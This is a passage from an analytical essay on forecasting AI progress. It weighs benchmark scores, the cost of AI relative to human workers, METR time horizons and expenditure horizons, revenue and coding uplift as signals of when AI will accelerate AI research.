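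At first, the group relied on METR's time horizons to estimate how capable such an AI would have to be. In mid-2026 it added two other indicators, revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

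log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives a date in spring 2028. The calculation doesn't include price, but it reflects cost, because a model that is too expensive for engineers to use doesn't make them faster.

The November 2026 update moved the forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is reached, roughly, when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, a 50% chance of arrival before 2029.

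Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But a July 2026 addition to Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on other quantitative measures at about 75% of the scenario's pace. Outsiders can't check much of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

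Retail prices matter little to this forecast because Anthropic runs its own models and doesn't pay the listed price per token. Its real cost is that computers running research agents can't train new models or serve customers at the same time. An AI company may find this worthwhile long before an ordinary business could afford the same work, so AI could speed up AI research well before it is widely used.

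### What METR's time horizons leave out

Many of these forecasts use METR's time horizons. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time, and then checks whether the model had enough tokens. METR aims to measure what a model can do, so a horizon is closest to a first demonstration. Lifland and Jurkovic turned the horizon into a measure of price parity by also requiring the AI to be at least as fast and cheap as a person. They thought this wouldn't change METR's published results, because the AI runs had cost less than hiring people to do the same tasks would have.

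In a July research note, METR (2026) acknowledges that time horizons don't fully specify a budget. This matters little if a model stops improving well before it costs as much as a person, but if it is still improving at that point, the measured horizon depends on how much the tester spends.

METR therefore proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people become better value than an AI agent. It tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants told METR that improving the speed by 1% took about 16 hours of work, so METR estimated that a 1% improvement by people costs roughly $2,500. AI agents tried to improve a program that people had already optimized heavily, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. According to The Decoder's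 *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

Cheaper tokens would have changed little. In most of the agents' attempts, running experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, so even free tokens would have cut it by at most about 30%. The agents also ran out of useful ideas. METR thinks a more efficient harness would lower the cost considerably, but probably wouldn't raise the largest speedup the agents could find.

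### How long is the gap?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that lower prices lead to much more use. If costs do fall that fast, an expensive first demonstration should become affordable fairly soon. Altman has an interest in customers believing this, but his claim is reasonable for typical tests because a tenfold fall is within the range Gundlach and colleagues measured, though at its upper end.

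A commenter on the AI Futures Project's model used the same tenfold rate to argue for caution. The commenter suggested that companies might reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) in 2028 but be unable to deploy it economically until 2030. An Automated Coder might likewise appear in 2031 but not become economical until 2035.

Both gaps follow from a simple formula:

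gap in years = log(AI price ÷ human price) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

| Yearly fall in price | AI starts 10 times too expensive | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 100-fold | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |

So the commenter's two-year gap implies that the first such system costs 100 times as much as a person, and the four-year gap implies 10,000 times. By the current estimate, the o3 preview cost about 900 times as much as a person on ARC-AGI-1, so 100 is plausible for a record obtained by brute force. But 10,000 seems too high for an AI coder, because a company would be unlikely to spend $1 million on a job an engineer does for $100, except as a demonstration.

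Businesses may also not switch to AI until it costs less than a person does. If they wait until it costs a tenth as much, a system that starts at 100 times the cost of a person has to become 1,000 times cheaper. That takes 4.3 years if costs fall fivefold each year, three years if they fall tenfold and 1.5 years if they fall a hundredfold.

One of the group's forecasters replied that the Automated Coder's definition already includes efficiency. In the commenter's second case, the milestone would therefore arrive in 2035, because the 2031 system would have the same abilities but cost too much to qualify. A reader who wants to know when such abilities will first exist still needs the earlier date. The forecaster also argued that most of the recent progress hadn't come from spending more per task. GPT-4o leveled off at tasks of about 10 minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 could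 do tasks of over two hours. No realistic amount of spending would have let GPT-4o complete the longer tasks, so there was no earlier price to compare with.

Ord argues that trends in ability are misleading when spending per task is also rising. A later reanalysis of METR's data on individual runs disputes this. It found that, on completed tasks close to each model's time horizon, the newest models cost about 3% as much as a person, with no upward trend. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29. Ord's method gave a much higher cost because it divided the spending limit needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. The limit has to be high enough for tasks much longer than the horizon, because those tasks also affect the measurement.

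The reanalysis also tested a spending limit of one thirty-second of the human price. Horizons still doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no limit, which is strong evidence that higher spending did not drive the trend. The 3% figure is less certain because it counts only successes, which favors tasks that happened to be cheap. Including failures raised the cost noticeably for some of OpenAI's reasoning models. Lifland and Jurkovic had found a similar ratio in an earlier METR chart, where AI was about 30 times cheaper than people at the median but only 5 to 10 times cheaper on average, because a few runs cost far more than the rest.

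On METR's software tasks, price parity has usually come with the first demonstration, while on ARC-AGI-1 it took over a year. This is probably because developers got the results in different ways. Sampling an answer a thousand times makes a record very expensive, but an agent that works through a job once can be cheap from the start. Commenters who add two years to every milestone assume that future milestones will be more like the o3 preview.

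### Score and price at three dates

Comparing score and price as signals requires a measure of actual use. ARC-AGI puzzles have no commercial use, so the measure in the table is AI's effect on work at Anthropic.

| Date | What the best score suggested | What the price suggested | What followed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1: AI could solve new puzzles better than the average crowd worker | About $3,000 per task at the time's estimate: far too expensive for years | Around September 2025, Anthropic staff reported a coding uplift of 1.25 |
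| December 2025 | 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2: AI was close to the average person on harder puzzles | $1.90 for nearly the same score: AI was already cheaper than people | By April 2026, staff reported an uplift of 4 |
| July 2026 | 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 1.5%: AI was improving quickly on unfamiliar games | 2 to 4 cents per grid puzzle, but no price yet for a high score on the games | In October, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before |

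This comparison is rough. Anthropic's staff know AI tools unusually well and may overestimate how much the tools help. METR estimated a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study of developers, but thought this was too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Puzzle scores also don't cause coding to speed up, though at best both reflect improvements in the same models.

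In December 2024, the larger o3 run cost about 600 times the human price by the estimate of the time. Someone who expected costs to fall tenfold a year would have predicted parity in autumn 2027, but it came by February 2026, more than a year and a half earlier. The larger run was misleading because so much of its cost was avoidable. The smaller run would have been a better guide. It cost about $20 per task, four times as much as a person, which implied parity in July 2025, and a model with a similar score was cheaper than people by late 2025.

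The high score suggested that useful AI problem solving was near, but someone who expected quick adoption would have been too early. In a METR trial in the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. In this case, the high price was a better guide to the following year than the score, even though it made the wait seem longer than it was.

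A year later, anyone could get near-average human performance for less than it cost to pay a person, which hadn't been true of the o3 preview's result. Only the price showed this change. Within months, reported coding uplift rose sharply, and the leading model's METR time horizon rose from about five hours (Claude Opus 4.5) to about 12 (Opus 4.6).

In July 2026, the jump in Claude Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score was an earlier sign of progress than price. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributed the jump to better logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. A forecaster who looked only at prices couldn't have predicted this, because nobody can measure the price of a score until a system reaches it. The two-cent price on ARC-AGI-1 showed only that an older kind of problem had become cheap to solve.

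### Task length, revenue and share of work

A time horizon can keep rising after a model has solved every puzzle, unlike a test score, which stops at 100%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

It is hard to forecast from time horizons. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Two months later, Cotra called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), since Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*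 (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in November.

Task length is a poor guide to how well AI does work that is hard to check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Horizons also seem to be much shorter in companies' everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster who treats benchmark horizons as the length of real assignments AI can complete could therefore expect wide use several doublings too soon.

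Revenue is a closer measure of wide use, because customers pay only for AI they expect to be worth its price. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's revenue grew about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. It extends this relationship to the revenue it would expect when an Automated Coder arrives. But revenue is price times quantity, so if prices fall tenfold in a year while revenue grows tenfold, customers are buying 100 times as much. If they switch to more expensive models instead, revenue can grow tenfold with far less additional use. Revenue also excludes free use and most use of open-weight models, so it may barely reflect the cheapest problem solving.

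The share of work that AI does comes closest to measuring use directly, but it is easy to count the wrong thing. More lines of code, for example, don't mean proportionally more research. METR notes that Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in merged lines of code with its Mythos model, while staff estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold. In an Anthropic survey, only 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of work on its harness, so a measure based on replacing people would have shown much less change than one based on lines of code.
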